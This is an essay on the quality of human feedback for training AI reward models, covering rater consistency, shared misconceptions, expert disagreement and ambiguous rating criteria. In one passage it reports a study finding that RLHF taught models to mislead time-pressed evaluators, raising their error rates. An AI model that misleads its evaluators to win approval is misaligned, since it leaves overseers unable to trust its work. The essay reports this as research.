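Suppose two people rate five increasingly dangerous prompts about weapons and five harmless prompts about cooking. The first gives every weapons prompt 100 and every cooking prompt 0, and looks perfectly consistent because the scores don't vary within either theme. The second also gives every cooking prompt 0, but scores the weapons prompts 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. These weapons scores vary about 70% as much as a random selection of the rater's scores would, so the second rater looks much less consistent, despite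 having judged the prompts more carefully.

The rater who looks consistent also gives a higher average score, 50 instead of 30. Raters who give near-maximum scores throughout a harmful theme automatically look consistent, and a panel of them will be stricter. This could explain at least part of why the more consistent half of raters scored prompts 13 points higher on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as evidence that inconsistency goes with more permissive judgements. They leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. In this example, it would remove the rater who can tell a mildly worrying prompt from a very dangerous one.

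### Telling a change of mind from noise

When someone's answers change, a developer needs to know why. Suppose a participant chooses patient A in five sessions and then patient B in the next five. If they thought about it and changed their mind, the developer should use the later answers and conclude that they now prefer B, but if they were wavering at random, the developer should use all ten and conclude that they have no clear preference. The developer can't tell which happened from response stability, because it doesn't depend on the order of the answers. This participant scores 50%, lower than the average for someone tossing a coin.

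The order of someone's answers helps distinguish a change of mind from random answering, because a considered change of mind usually lasts. Someone who answers a question ten times by tossing a coin has only about a 2% chance of switching exactly once. With fewer repetitions, the order is much weaker evidence. If the first two coin tosses give different answers, there is a 50% chance that the third will match the second, and the change will seem to have lasted.

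In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked participants to judge the same dilemmas a third time, and 241 gave usable answers. Participants who had crossed the midpoint of the scale on a dilemma between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of crossing it again. This suggests that most were torn and had not reached a new conclusion. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the crossings.

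Only a minority of the changes in people's judgements over a week or two therefore seem to come from reasoning. The evidence isn't conclusive, since people are often wrong about why their judgements changed. Someone could also change their mind for a good reason and then find a better reason to change it back.

Another sign of a considered change is that it affects related questions. Someone who decides that dependants shouldn't count ought to change their answer wherever dependants had been decisive, while random wavering would mostly affect close calls. Researchers can look for this pattern by comparing models from different sessions, as the kidney studies did.

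But even a lasting change that affects many questions may not come from careful thought. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations for why people with stable answers came to rely on fewer facts. They may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers the better guide. Or they may have tired after hundreds of comparisons and started looking only at the most important fact, in which case the earlier answers are better. Both explanations would produce the same choices, so the choices alone can't show which is right.

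Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers also need to know people's reasons. For the interviewee who came to see working hours as a sign of quality of life, a record of choices would show that working hours had begun to matter, but not why.

Some quality checks count every changed answer against the rater. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes a way to monitor raters by giving them the same item twice, and suggests that their pay could depend on how often their answers match. It assumes that a fully committed rater will be highly consistent. This assumption is reasonable for easy comparisons, where the check would catch people who click at random. On hard comparisons, the check would reward people for remembering and repeating their first answer, even if they no longer agreed with it.

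## When a value question needs knowledge the respondent lacks

Someone with a false belief may give the same answer every time, so a stable answer isn't necessarily an informed one. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell give the example of whether a particular injury amounts to medical malpractice, which can depend on both facts and values.

### Three questions inside one verdict

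Suppose a patient loses the feeling in one hand after an operation. A scan beforehand might have shown that a nerve lay in an unusual place, but the surgeon did not order one. To judge whether this was malpractice, a respondent needs to know what the law requires of surgeons, and what this surgeon could have known about the nerve and the risk of operating without a scan. They also need a view on how much risk a surgeon may take with someone's hand. Legal and medical training help with the law and the surgeon's knowledge. Neither can settle how much risk is acceptable, although the law may have set a level for legal purposes.

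Three people who agree about the law might reason as follows:

| Respondent | Risk they think the surgeon took | Highest risk they would accept | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | Not malpractice |
| Plumber | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | Malpractice |
| Baker | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 | Not malpractice |

The teacher and the plumber have the same values but disagree about a fact, so they reach opposite verdicts. The teacher and the baker reach the same verdict, but they would disagree if both learned that the risk was 1 in 50.

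Irving and Askell expected value judgements to be mixed with factual ones. They pointed out that when people judge what an AI system should say, the "better" statements might include "rain falls from clouds", which is simply true. They also doubted that anyone modelling human values could cleanly separate the values from the facts.

### Errors that many people share

The developer of a reward model usually sees respondents' verdicts but not the beliefs behind them. Suppose 100 respondents all accept risks of up to 1 in 100, like the teacher, and the true risk was 1 in 1,000, but 70 of them believe it was 1 in 10, perhaps because they have seen the same television drama. Those 70 choose a reply that blames the surgeon, so it scores ln(70/30), or about 0.85, higher than one that defends the surgeon. If they had known the true risk, all 100 would have defended the surgeon.

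A well-informed AI system could draw an even worse conclusion. If it has learned from medical textbooks that the risk was 1 in 1,000, and assumes the respondents knew this too, it would infer from their answers that most people won't accept even so small a risk. Nobody in the example holds that view, so the system would have mistaken a false belief about surgery for a value.

Averaging helps when people make different mistakes. If each of 101 respondents independently has a 60% chance of getting a fact right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if a common misconception lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time, and adding more respondents will lower that further.

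Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, found what looks like a shared error in about 12,000 public votes on chatbots that search the web. For a sample of about 800 conversations, they used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. People tended to prefer replies with more supporting citations (a coefficient of 0.29 in a Bradley–Terry model), but they liked irrelevant citations almost as much (0.27). Voters presumably assumed that cited claims were supported, without opening the pages. If so, collecting more votes would make the estimates more precise without correcting the error.

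Researchers seem to look more closely at citations. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected over 20,000 votes from researchers on answers to scientific questions. These voters also favoured supporting citations (0.155), but marked answers down for citations that were irrelevant or contradicted the claim (−0.154). Both results are correlations, and the two sites differed in more than their voters. For example, SciArena's questions were about scientific literature, where people may expect to check sources.

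### How often lay evaluators miss errors

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, tested whether members of the public notice bad medical advice. They showed 115 people 15 short chatbot conversations, five of which contained inaccurate advice. Depending on the conversation, between 11% and 36% of people agreed that the inaccurate advice was accurate. The most convincing error concerned a headache with disturbed vision. People who felt confident about understanding health information did not trust the advice significantly more or less than others did. Denecke and Gabarron decided which advice was accurate without having a clinician check it.

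A majority vote would have rejected the inaccurate advice in all five cases, although the margin for the headache was only 48 to 41. But the researchers had asked an AI tool to write inaccurate advice, and errors that a model makes unprompted may be harder to spot. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used ordinary answers from a language model, which four physicians checked for accuracy. Lay people rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers.

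People also miss errors made by an AI system that is supposed to help them. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which mainly tests reasoning. When the AI system gave a wrong answer, they corrected it only 27.5–47.5% of the time, depending on what accompanied the answer. They did so most often when the answer came with an explanation written by a language model.

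Some of what looks like ignorance in respondents may result from how the developer presents information. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people reporting illegal content online had to choose the legal provision that applied, with advice from an AI system. When the system was wrong, people who saw a conventional explanation of its suggestion chose correctly 46% of the time, compared with 74% for people who used "evaluative AI", which is meant to help them weigh the evidence for and against different options.

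Training a system to win approval can make these errors more common. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that RLHF raised the error rate of evaluators working under time limits from 42.9% to 58.5% on reading questions in one version of the experiment, and from 31.3% to 45.7% on computer programs.

### Asking experts instead

Experts can also be wrong about the facts, so asking people who know the subject may not solve the problem. In *DeepFact* (2026), PhD-level experts checked claims in AI-written research reports on their own specialties and judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments.

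Experts can also disagree about what a good answer is even when they know the facts. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies that four language models had written to invented messages about mental health problems. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the rating scales together, practising on examples and discussing where their scores differed. Each then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and the likelihood of harm.

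Jafari and colleagues measured inter-rater reliability, which is how far different people agree when they rate the same items, corrected for chance. Their main statistic, the intraclass correlation, is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters or random error. A value of 1 would mean that all raters gave each reply the same score, and a value near 0 would mean that scores depended almost entirely on the rater and on chance.

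By convention, reliability below 0.40 is poor, and the eight factors ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The lowest was "boundaries", or how clearly a reply explains the limits of an AI system. Only about 9% of the variation in those scores came from differences between the replies. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised reliability to between 0.22 and 0.56, but an average of conflicting standards may not match any psychiatrist's view of a good reply.

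These figures make the disagreement look more extreme than it was, because the statistic also falls when replies are so similar in quality that raters have little difference to detect. On average, a psychiatrist's score was only about half a point from the mean of the three scores, so the psychiatrists were rarely at opposite ends of the scale.

On boundaries, though, the psychiatrists agreed less than chance would predict. Jafari and colleagues also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Boundaries scored −0.20. Three other factors scored slightly below zero, but so close to it that their true values could be zero or higher.

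The negative figure can arise even if the psychiatrists didn't rank the replies in opposite orders. Alpha estimates chance agreement by pooling everyone's scores, so two people who stick to different parts of the scale will agree less than chance predicts. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries, while Expert A spread scores across 3, 4 and 5.

Interviews after the ratings explained why the scores differed. Expert C had given high marks only to replies that explicitly reminded the user they were talking to an AI system and not a professional, and few did. Expert A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The psychiatrists also described different overall outlooks:

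| Psychiatrist | Main concern | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | Whether the reply could hurt someone | 4.19 |
| Expert B | Whether it would encourage the person to seek help | 3.76 |
| Expert C | Whether it suited the person's culture and circumstances | 3.64 |

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent but incompatible clinical outlooks. Haidt's work suggests that the psychiatrists may have come up with these outlooks after giving their ratings, but Expert C's rule about reminders predicts the long run of 2s so well that it was probably the real reason for them. The interviews are less convincing about the two harm ratings, because the paper describes 5 as the best score in one place and as the most harmful in another, so Expert C's high scores for harm could mean that the replies seemed very safe or very dangerous.

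Jafari and colleagues also report that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Scores differed from the three raters' mean by an average of 0.60 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for those that risked supporting self-harm, and 0.46 for replies about ADHD. However, the average difference was also 0.60 for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations, marginally higher than for suicide before rounding, so the pattern isn't specific to suicide. The gap between suicide and ADHD is probably real, but it is only about a seventh of a point.

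### What better information could settle

Three psychiatrists, all trained at American institutions, can't represent their whole profession, but the study shows that shared training and a practice session don't guarantee agreement. It can't show how much of the disagreement is about values, because the psychiatrists lacked information they would normally have.

These psychiatrists saw only one message and one reply, whereas in a clinic they could see the patient, ask questions and read the patient's history. Expert B said that raters had to picture the person receiving the reply, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Hidden context caused the same problem in the painkiller question, and a developer could reduce it by describing the patient.

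*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) provides some evidence of how much this might help. They analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether AI replies to medical questions met set criteria. For part of the data, other physicians had identified what was uncertain about each question.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
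|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Medicine itself has no clear answer | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing information or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed no more when medicine had no clear answer than when nothing was uncertain, perhaps because they could agree that nobody knows. They disagreed about twice as often when the question left something out or was ambiguous. If fixing those questions lowered their disagreement rate to 13.2%, about three in ten of the disagreements in the table would disappear. This estimate is generous, since the questions may have differed in other ways and nobody tested what happens when the missing details are added.

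Borgohain and Mariathas put more weight on their finding that the type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Most of the disagreement therefore has some other cause. The two results are compatible. Physicians still agreed on 72% of the cases with missing information or ambiguous wording, so these problems don't reliably predict disagreement.

One possible cause is that individual psychiatrists were inconsistent. Each rated each reply only once, so nobody knows how often they would have given a different rating a second time. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same borderline breast biopsies twice and agreed with their own first diagnosis only 53% of the time. Those pathologists were trying to identify a disease, so their inconsistency had little to do with values.

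Clearer instructions could settle some of the rest. If the rating scale had said that a good score for boundaries required an explicit reminder, Experts A and C would presumably have given much more similar scores. Clinicians can agree fairly well when they apply one shared criterion. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians and the author judged whether 50 AI replies had handled uncertainty appropriately. Their agreement was 0.64 on kappa, a statistic where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Even so, one clinician approved 52% of the replies and the other 70%.

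But an instruction to look for reminders would only hide the disagreement between Experts A and C about whether a chatbot *should* include one. That disagreement is also partly factual. Expert C worries that a chatbot can't know how isolated its users are or whom they might consult, while Expert B worries that a cold or generic reply will drive people away. A trial could measure the effects of reminders.

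Suppose a study found that, for every 1,000 users in distress, reminders to see a professional led 20 more people to do so and 30 more to close the chat and seek no help. Psychiatrists who accepted those numbers would still have to decide how many people left without help are too many for each person who sees a professional, and how much worse it is if one of those left without help is suicidal. They could learn from more clinical data what happens to each group, but not how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain.

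Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would resolve such differences, because one expert would have to give up their clinical philosophy. They also fear that experts who talk for long enough will conform to the group. This may be too pessimistic, since a psychiatrist who learned that reminders drove away far more people than expected might change their mind without changing their philosophy.

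### Who should answer which part

For the malpractice question, a developer could ask lawyers what the law requires, and ask surgeons what the risk was and whether a competent colleague would have foreseen it. The developer could then give these facts to a wider group, including patients, and ask how much risk is acceptable. Once told that the risk was 1 in 1,000, the plumber would no longer blame the surgeon. The baker would still accept far more risk than the teacher, and the developer could now see from the data that they differ in values.

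The same division would suit many comparisons of chatbot replies. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate three models' answers to patients' questions. The physicians noticed differences in accuracy and completeness, while the lay people rated all three models about equally well. For one model, answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand. The study is small, and the answers contained few errors, so it can't show who is better at finding them. But it makes sense to ask physicians whether an answer is accurate and patients whether they can follow it.

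It is less obvious whom to ask when a criterion mixes skill with personal experience. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers agreed only weakly with trained experts about how empathic messages were (a median kappa of 0.33), and tended to give higher ratings. The researchers treat the experts' ratings as the standard, which is reasonable for judging whether a message shows a skill that experts have learned to recognise. But ordinary readers' reactions are also evidence about whether the message would comfort someone.

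Splitting a question into factual and value parts takes more people and more time, and problems can arise when the developer explains the facts to respondents. Lay respondents may misunderstand a risk of 1 in 1,000, or react differently if the developer describes it as 999 safe operations out of 1,000. The developer also can't always separate the facts from the values. What a surgeon "could have known" depends partly on how much effort we can reasonably demand, which is a value judgement. Asking people which outcomes they prefer, instead of which decision is right, would move more of the factual work to experts, but someone would still have to describe the outcomes.

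Experts may also know things about the value question that other people don't. A psychiatrist who has treated hundreds of suicidal patients has heard what many of them later regretted or were grateful for. This is a good reason to let respondents hear from experts before they answer, but a weaker reason to let experts answer for them.

If experts decide the value part, their own priorities enter the data and look like professional knowledge. Surgeons may accept a risk because they see it every week, or favour a lenient standard because they could be the next to face a complaint. If most surgeons think this way, a developer who checks only whether they agree with each other will find nothing wrong. Jafari and colleagues point out that patients, carers and community health workers may judge a chatbot by different standards, based on their experience of mental health care. They expect that including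 these groups would make the disagreement more complicated.

A developer who wanted higher reliability could hire only psychiatrists who share Expert A's outlook. Their scores would probably agree much better, but the reward model would then learn little about the people Expert B feared would close the chat, or about those whose circumstances worried Expert C.

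## Rating criteria that people interpret differently

Experts A and C disagreed about "boundaries" largely because they had different ideas of what the word required. Common criteria such as "helpful", "harmful" and "appropriate" are at least as open to interpretation. When two people disagree about whether a reply is helpful, one may be judging whether it tells the user anything useful, while the other is judging whether it would make the user feel better.

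A rating question has measurement invariance if it means the same thing to everyone who answers it. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that "helpful" may lack this property, because raters could take it to mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. If they do, a developer who pools their scores would be combining answers to different questions.

### Two consistent raters

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they lost their job yesterday and don't know what to do. Two raters each score three replies from 0 to 10 for helpfulness. One rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, and the other takes it to mean comforting.

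| Reply | "Helpful" as informative | "Helpful" as comforting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to claim benefits | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Sympathises and asks how the user is coping | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Offers brief sympathy and a link to the benefits office | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The brief reply has the highest average, though each rater prefers a different one of the other two. The average measures neither how informative the replies are nor how comforting they are, and the raters agree about both. They would both have answered 9, 2 and 6 if the developer had asked how informative the replies were, and 2, 9 and 6 if the developer had asked how comforting they were.

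The average score also depends on whom the developer happens to hire. If four in five raters read "helpful" as informative, the reply about benefits would average 7.6 and the sympathetic one 3.4. If only one in five did, the two scores would swap, even though nobody's view of the replies had changed.

Repeating the question would not reveal that the two raters interpret the criterion differently. Both would repeat their own scores next week, so a check for contradictory answers would find none. Their answers would look like genuine preferences in Ghafouri and colleagues' classification, and they are, but the preferences are about different things.

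The two raters' scores are reliable, in the sense that each rater would give them again. They are valid only if they measure what the developer wanted to know, and even perfect agreement between raters doesn't establish that. If every rater reads "helpful" as informative, but the developer wanted to know which reply would best support someone in distress, the raters will agree on the wrong reply. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of grading student answers, adds that an AI grader that was more accurate than the human graders would lower agreement. Developers tend to check agreement, but *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) finds that they rarely consider whether their labels capture the intended concept.

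### What people mean by "truthful" and "harmful"

People hold different standards even for words that sound precise. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for an ideal AI system. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49%. But some of these people wanted expert consensus, others wanted to hear all sides and form their own opinion, and a few wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular. A reply that gave only the expert consensus on a disputed subject would satisfy some of them and look evasive to others.

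The people who sorted these instructions had the same difficulty. Two of them independently labelled a sample with the values it mentioned, and their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.49. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale think the disagreement came from "divergent but stable interpretations" of certain labels, including "Helpful, Friendship & Love". Requests for a "helpful" system could fit either that label or "Utility", and the paper describes such requests under both.

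Some disagreements arise simply because one rater is stricter than another. For *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disability, four raters scored how harmful prompts were. Their median scores ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.99). A developer can correct for strictness by adjusting each rater's scores, or avoid the problem by asking which of two prompts is worse. Neither method would help with the two readings of "helpful", because those raters ranked the replies in opposite orders.

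### Finding out what raters understood

A developer can check whether people interpret a question differently by testing for differential item functioning. This occurs when people with the same level of the quality a question is meant to measure still answer it differently. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applies the test to AI models instead of raters. It checks whether, among models with the same estimated ability to refuse harmful requests, those from one developer are more likely to pass a particular test item. If they are, the item is probably measuring something besides that ability.

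A developer could ask two groups of raters how accurate, practical, warm and helpful each chatbot reply is, then compare the helpfulness scores only where raters gave the same answers to the other three questions. Suppose both groups consider a reply accurate, practical and cold, but one group gives it 8 for helpfulness and the other gives it 4. Because they agree on the other three qualities, they probably differ over what "helpful" means or how much warmth contributes to it. The test would miss this kind of disagreement among raters if both interpretations were equally common in each group.

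Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used a related method to compare nine language models with human raters of hateful comments. The raters answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was disrespectful or called for violence. For any two neighbouring answers on a scale, the method predicts how likely a rater is to choose the more hateful one:

log-odds = comment's hatefulness − question's difficulty − rater's reluctance − threshold between the two answers

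Suppose these figures are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0. The log-odds are then 0.5, or a 62% chance of the more hateful answer. If a rater chooses it only 27% of the time, the log-odds are −1, and the formula needs a further correction of 1.5 for that rater on that question. The formula already allows for the rater's general reluctance, so the correction suggests that they read this question differently.

Thirty of the 90 corrections (one for each model on each question) were statistically significant. The models applied the label "hate speech" more readily than expected, but generally gave high ratings less readily on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. After examining the largest disagreements, Sachdeva and Boudol suggested that the models took the severe questions more literally than people did. High agreement could also have hidden other faults. The models agreed well about violence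 (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758), even though the thresholds between the question's five answers were out of order, so a stronger answer did not always have a higher threshold than a weaker one.

These statistics can show that raters differ, but not what each rater has in mind. To find out, researchers use cognitive interviews, in which people think aloud while answering draft questions. Six practitioners did this for *EmpathiSEr* (2025), a questionnaire about empathy in software engineering. Several said that double-barrelled statements were hard to rate because they agreed with one part but not the other. Asking raters which reply is more "helpful and safe" has the same fault. In the example of the user who lost their job, an interviewer could ask both raters what they were looking for.

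Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distrust such explanations because people often can't report accurately how they made a decision. They instead fit a simple model to each rater's past labels to show what kinds of content lead that rater to call a text unsafe. This could reveal, for example, that a rater was judging the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply. Their objection seems weaker when an interviewer asks what a word means rather than why the rater made a choice, though a rater could still invent a definition to fit the scores they had given.

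### What people should return and what they do return

"Appropriate" has a further ambiguity, since it can mean either what is usual or what is right. The trust game in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* shows why this matters. Suppose an investor's money grows to £30 in the hands of a trustee, who must decide how much to give back. Two villages have these norms and habits:

| Village | What people say a trustee should return | What most trustees return |
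|---|---|---|
| North | £15 | £10 |
| South | £10 | £10 |

A researcher who asks what most people return will hear "£10" in both villages and conclude that the villages have the same norm. Asking what people *should* return reveals the difference, but averaging the answers from equal numbers of people in each village gives £12.50, which is not the norm in either village.

If the researcher asks whether returning £10 is appropriate, people in North who take this to mean "usual" will say yes, and those who take it to mean "right" will say no. They disagree because they interpret the question differently, so clearer wording would end the disagreement. A northerner and a southerner who both take the word to mean "right" will also disagree, but because their communities have different norms. If the correct answer depends on the community, as Irving and Askell suggested, the researcher needs to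 record which village each respondent comes from and say which village the question is about.

Even "should" doesn't remove all the ambiguity. A northerner who thinks the local norm is too generous could answer £15 to report the norm or £10 to give a personal opinion. An AI system that advises a visitor on how to avoid giving offence needs the £15 answer, but one that learns what this person values needs the £10 answer.

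### Precise and vague criteria

Raters might agree more if a criterion left them less to interpret. *PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) provides a small comparison in its test of a way for chatbots to refuse dangerous requests supportively. Two raters, a doctoral student in psychology and a business-informatics student, judged 50 replies on four criteria.

| Criterion | What raters had to judge | Answers | Kappa |
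|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Whether the reply refuses the harmful request | Yes or no | 0.85 |
| External references | Whether it points to a helpline, service or other resource | Yes or no | 0.89 |
| Psychological grounding | How well it uses a recognisable psychological strategy | 1 to 5 | 0.20 |
| Relevance | How far it is tailored to the user's situation | 1 to 5 | 0.29 |

Anyone can check whether a reply mentions a helpline, but to judge whether it contains a "coherent, well-executed strategy", raters must decide what counts as a strategy and how well a few sentences can carry one out.

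The comparison exaggerates the effect of vagueness, because the two vague criteria also had more possible answers. Ordinary kappa counts a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement. If one rater used the scores 1 to 4 equally often and another always scored one point higher, their kappa would be −0.23, even though they ranked the replies in the same order. One-point differences seem to have been common here. On the two vague criteria, the AI judge that Barmina and colleagues selected gave the same score as each rater 36–50% of the time, but came within one point 70–90% of the time.

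The AI judge gave higher scores for psychological grounding than either rater did, perhaps partly because they interpreted the criterion differently. Barmina and colleagues suspect that the raters compared replies with psychological theory in general, while the judge considered what was possible given the user's short message. They did not test this explanation, and they regard it as an open question which standard is better.

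A study of chatbots' replies to people with psychosis avoided the problem of different scales because all its criteria were yes-or-no questions. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) collected four chatbots' replies to 16 messages describing delusions or hallucinations. With advice from clinicians, they wrote seven criteria for unsafe replies, tried them on three other messages, and refined the definitions on which raters agreed poorly. Two raters then made 448 judgements each and agreed with a kappa of 0.80.

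The final definitions included borderline cases. For instance, a reply "validates" a delusion if it endorses the idea that the user is under surveillance, but not if it says the situation sounds stressful. A helpline counts as professional help, but a family member does not.

The preparation probably contributed to the high agreement. The raters' familiarity with the project may have contributed too, and Reese and colleagues plan to use people with no previous involvement next time. But some criteria were much harder to apply than others. A panel of three AI judges almost always agreed with the human consensus on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help (0.97). Agreement was only 0.34 on whether a reply encouraged, embellished or expanded on the delusion, or gave advice in line with it. Both were yes-or-no questions, so the gap can't be due to the number of possible answers.

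### What a stricter definition removes

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested whether stricter definitions help. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups, who labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
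| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition made no real difference. People who used it disagreed about much the same posts as people who gave a personal opinion, probably because they too relied on their own views. Detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement, but people were then judging whether a post met someone else's criteria, so their agreement doesn't show that they had come to share a view of what is hateful.

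Detail doesn't always have this effect. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, graders reached at least tentatively acceptable agreement on only 5 of 31 specific criteria in economics and 32 of 72 in medicine, but agreed more about an answer's overall quality. Raters may also ignore a definition. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) found that people given a detailed definition of non-violent crime sometimes filed a conversation under financial harm instead, as if only one category could apply. Three language models applied the definitions more uniformly, though they could all have made the same mistake.

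A definition may produce agreement by leaving out what people disagreed about. A developer could define a helpful reply as one that contains a specific step the user can take. Both raters of the replies about the lost job would then approve the one that explains how to claim benefits and reject the one that only offers sympathy. Their ratings would be a valid measure of whether replies contain practical steps. But the developer would have decided that comfort doesn't count as help, and the ratings would not record the view that it does.

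One of the seven faults in the psychosis criteria is challenging a delusion, which includes asking the user for evidence or saying that the belief is unlikely. Reese and colleagues worry that a challenge could make users look for more reasons to believe, but they also report that guidelines for clinicians recommend encouraging patients to re-evaluate their beliefs and consider other explanations. A clinician who wanted chatbots to do this gently would still have to record it as a challenge, and the scoring would count the reply as unsafe. Raters can therefore agree about what a reply does but disagree about whether it is harmful.

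The definition of professional help has a similar effect. It includes "local authorities", and one test message comes from someone who believes the police are behind a conspiracy against them. A reply that sent this user to the police could count as a proper referral, while one that suggested talking to a trusted sister would count as unsafe advice. There may be good reasons for both rules, but raters who follow them don't provide independent evidence that the rules are right.

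Whoever writes the definition often has to make such choices. Barmina and colleagues say that a tighter criterion for psychological grounding would require choosing particular theories. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a policy that requires an AI system to encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Clarifying these words means deciding whose understanding of them takes priority, so what looks like a wording problem can be a disagreement about values.

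Röttger and colleagues think neither approach is better in itself. A researcher who wants to know what people find hateful should let raters use their own judgement, while a company that needs to apply one content policy should write detailed guidelines. They see an advantage in writing down the chosen view, because others can then examine and challenge it. That requires the guidelines to be public, but Facebook's 300-page rules for moderators reached outsiders in 2021 through a whistleblower.

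## Whether an ambiguous value question has a correct answer

Agreement between raters doesn't show that their guidelines are right, so a developer who calls a value judgement mistaken needs some other account of the correct one. On the standard account, from Irving and Askell, the correct judgement is the answer the person would give with full knowledge, unlimited time and no biases. This works well for the plumber, who blamed the surgeon because of a false belief about the risk. But someone who chooses the rare beetle over the rare moss may have made no mistake that knowledge or time could correct. Irving and Askell themselves wrote in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium, the philosophical ideal they had in mind, is well defined for real people.

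### How reflective equilibrium works

The political philosopher John Rawls described the method in 1971, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains its steps. A person starts from their considered judgements, which are those they make when they are reasonably well informed, not scared or upset, and have nothing to gain from the result. Rawls would also set aside hesitant judgements. The person then looks for principles that explain the remaining judgements and extend to new cases. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, they may revise either one, and they reach equilibrium when their principles and judgements agree.

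Suppose someone is sure that it would be wrong to praise a friend's dull novel if the friend is about to quit a job to write, but fine to tell their grandmother they love the jumper she knitted when they don't. The principle "never lie" fits the first judgement but not the second. They trust their judgement about the jumper more than the principle, so they narrow the principle to "never lie to someone who will act on the answer". Then they realise that their grandmother will act on the answer too, by spending the winter knitting more jumpers. This time they keep the principle and give up the judgement, and decide to thank her for the trouble she took without praising the jumper.

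Rawls called the result a narrow equilibrium if the person has only tidied up the opinions they started with. A wide equilibrium requires them to consider every principle they could plausibly accept, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics. Rawls doubted that anyone could finish this task, but Irving and Askell's imaginary person could because they have unlimited time.

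The method may help with ambiguous questions. The person who wrote to the grandmother might not know what to tell a friend who wrote a novel purely for fun. But the principle they reached from the clearer cases also applies here, and it permits a white lie if the friend won't act on the answer. The question then has an answer that the person could not have given when first asked.

The choice of starting judgements therefore matters. The philosopher Joseph Raz objected that a lack of confidence is no reason to dismiss a judgement in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right views who feels a faint pull towards equality. If they discard every hesitant judgement, they also discard this one, which might have changed their mind.

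RLHF carries out only part of this method. Respondents judge cases, and someone else writes the principles or trains the model that generalises from those judgements. The respondents usually don't learn that their answer about the jumper conflicts with their answer about the novel, so they have no chance to revise either.

### Different routes to different answers

Rawls accepted that one person might have several possible equilibria, and that both their starting judgements and the "course of reflection itself" might affect which one they reach. If the grandchild had thought of the four extra jumpers at the start, they might never have narrowed the principle, and would then have concluded that all lies are wrong, including one to the friend who writes for fun. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments suggest that this can happen, since the order of the cases affected which general principles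 philosophers accepted.

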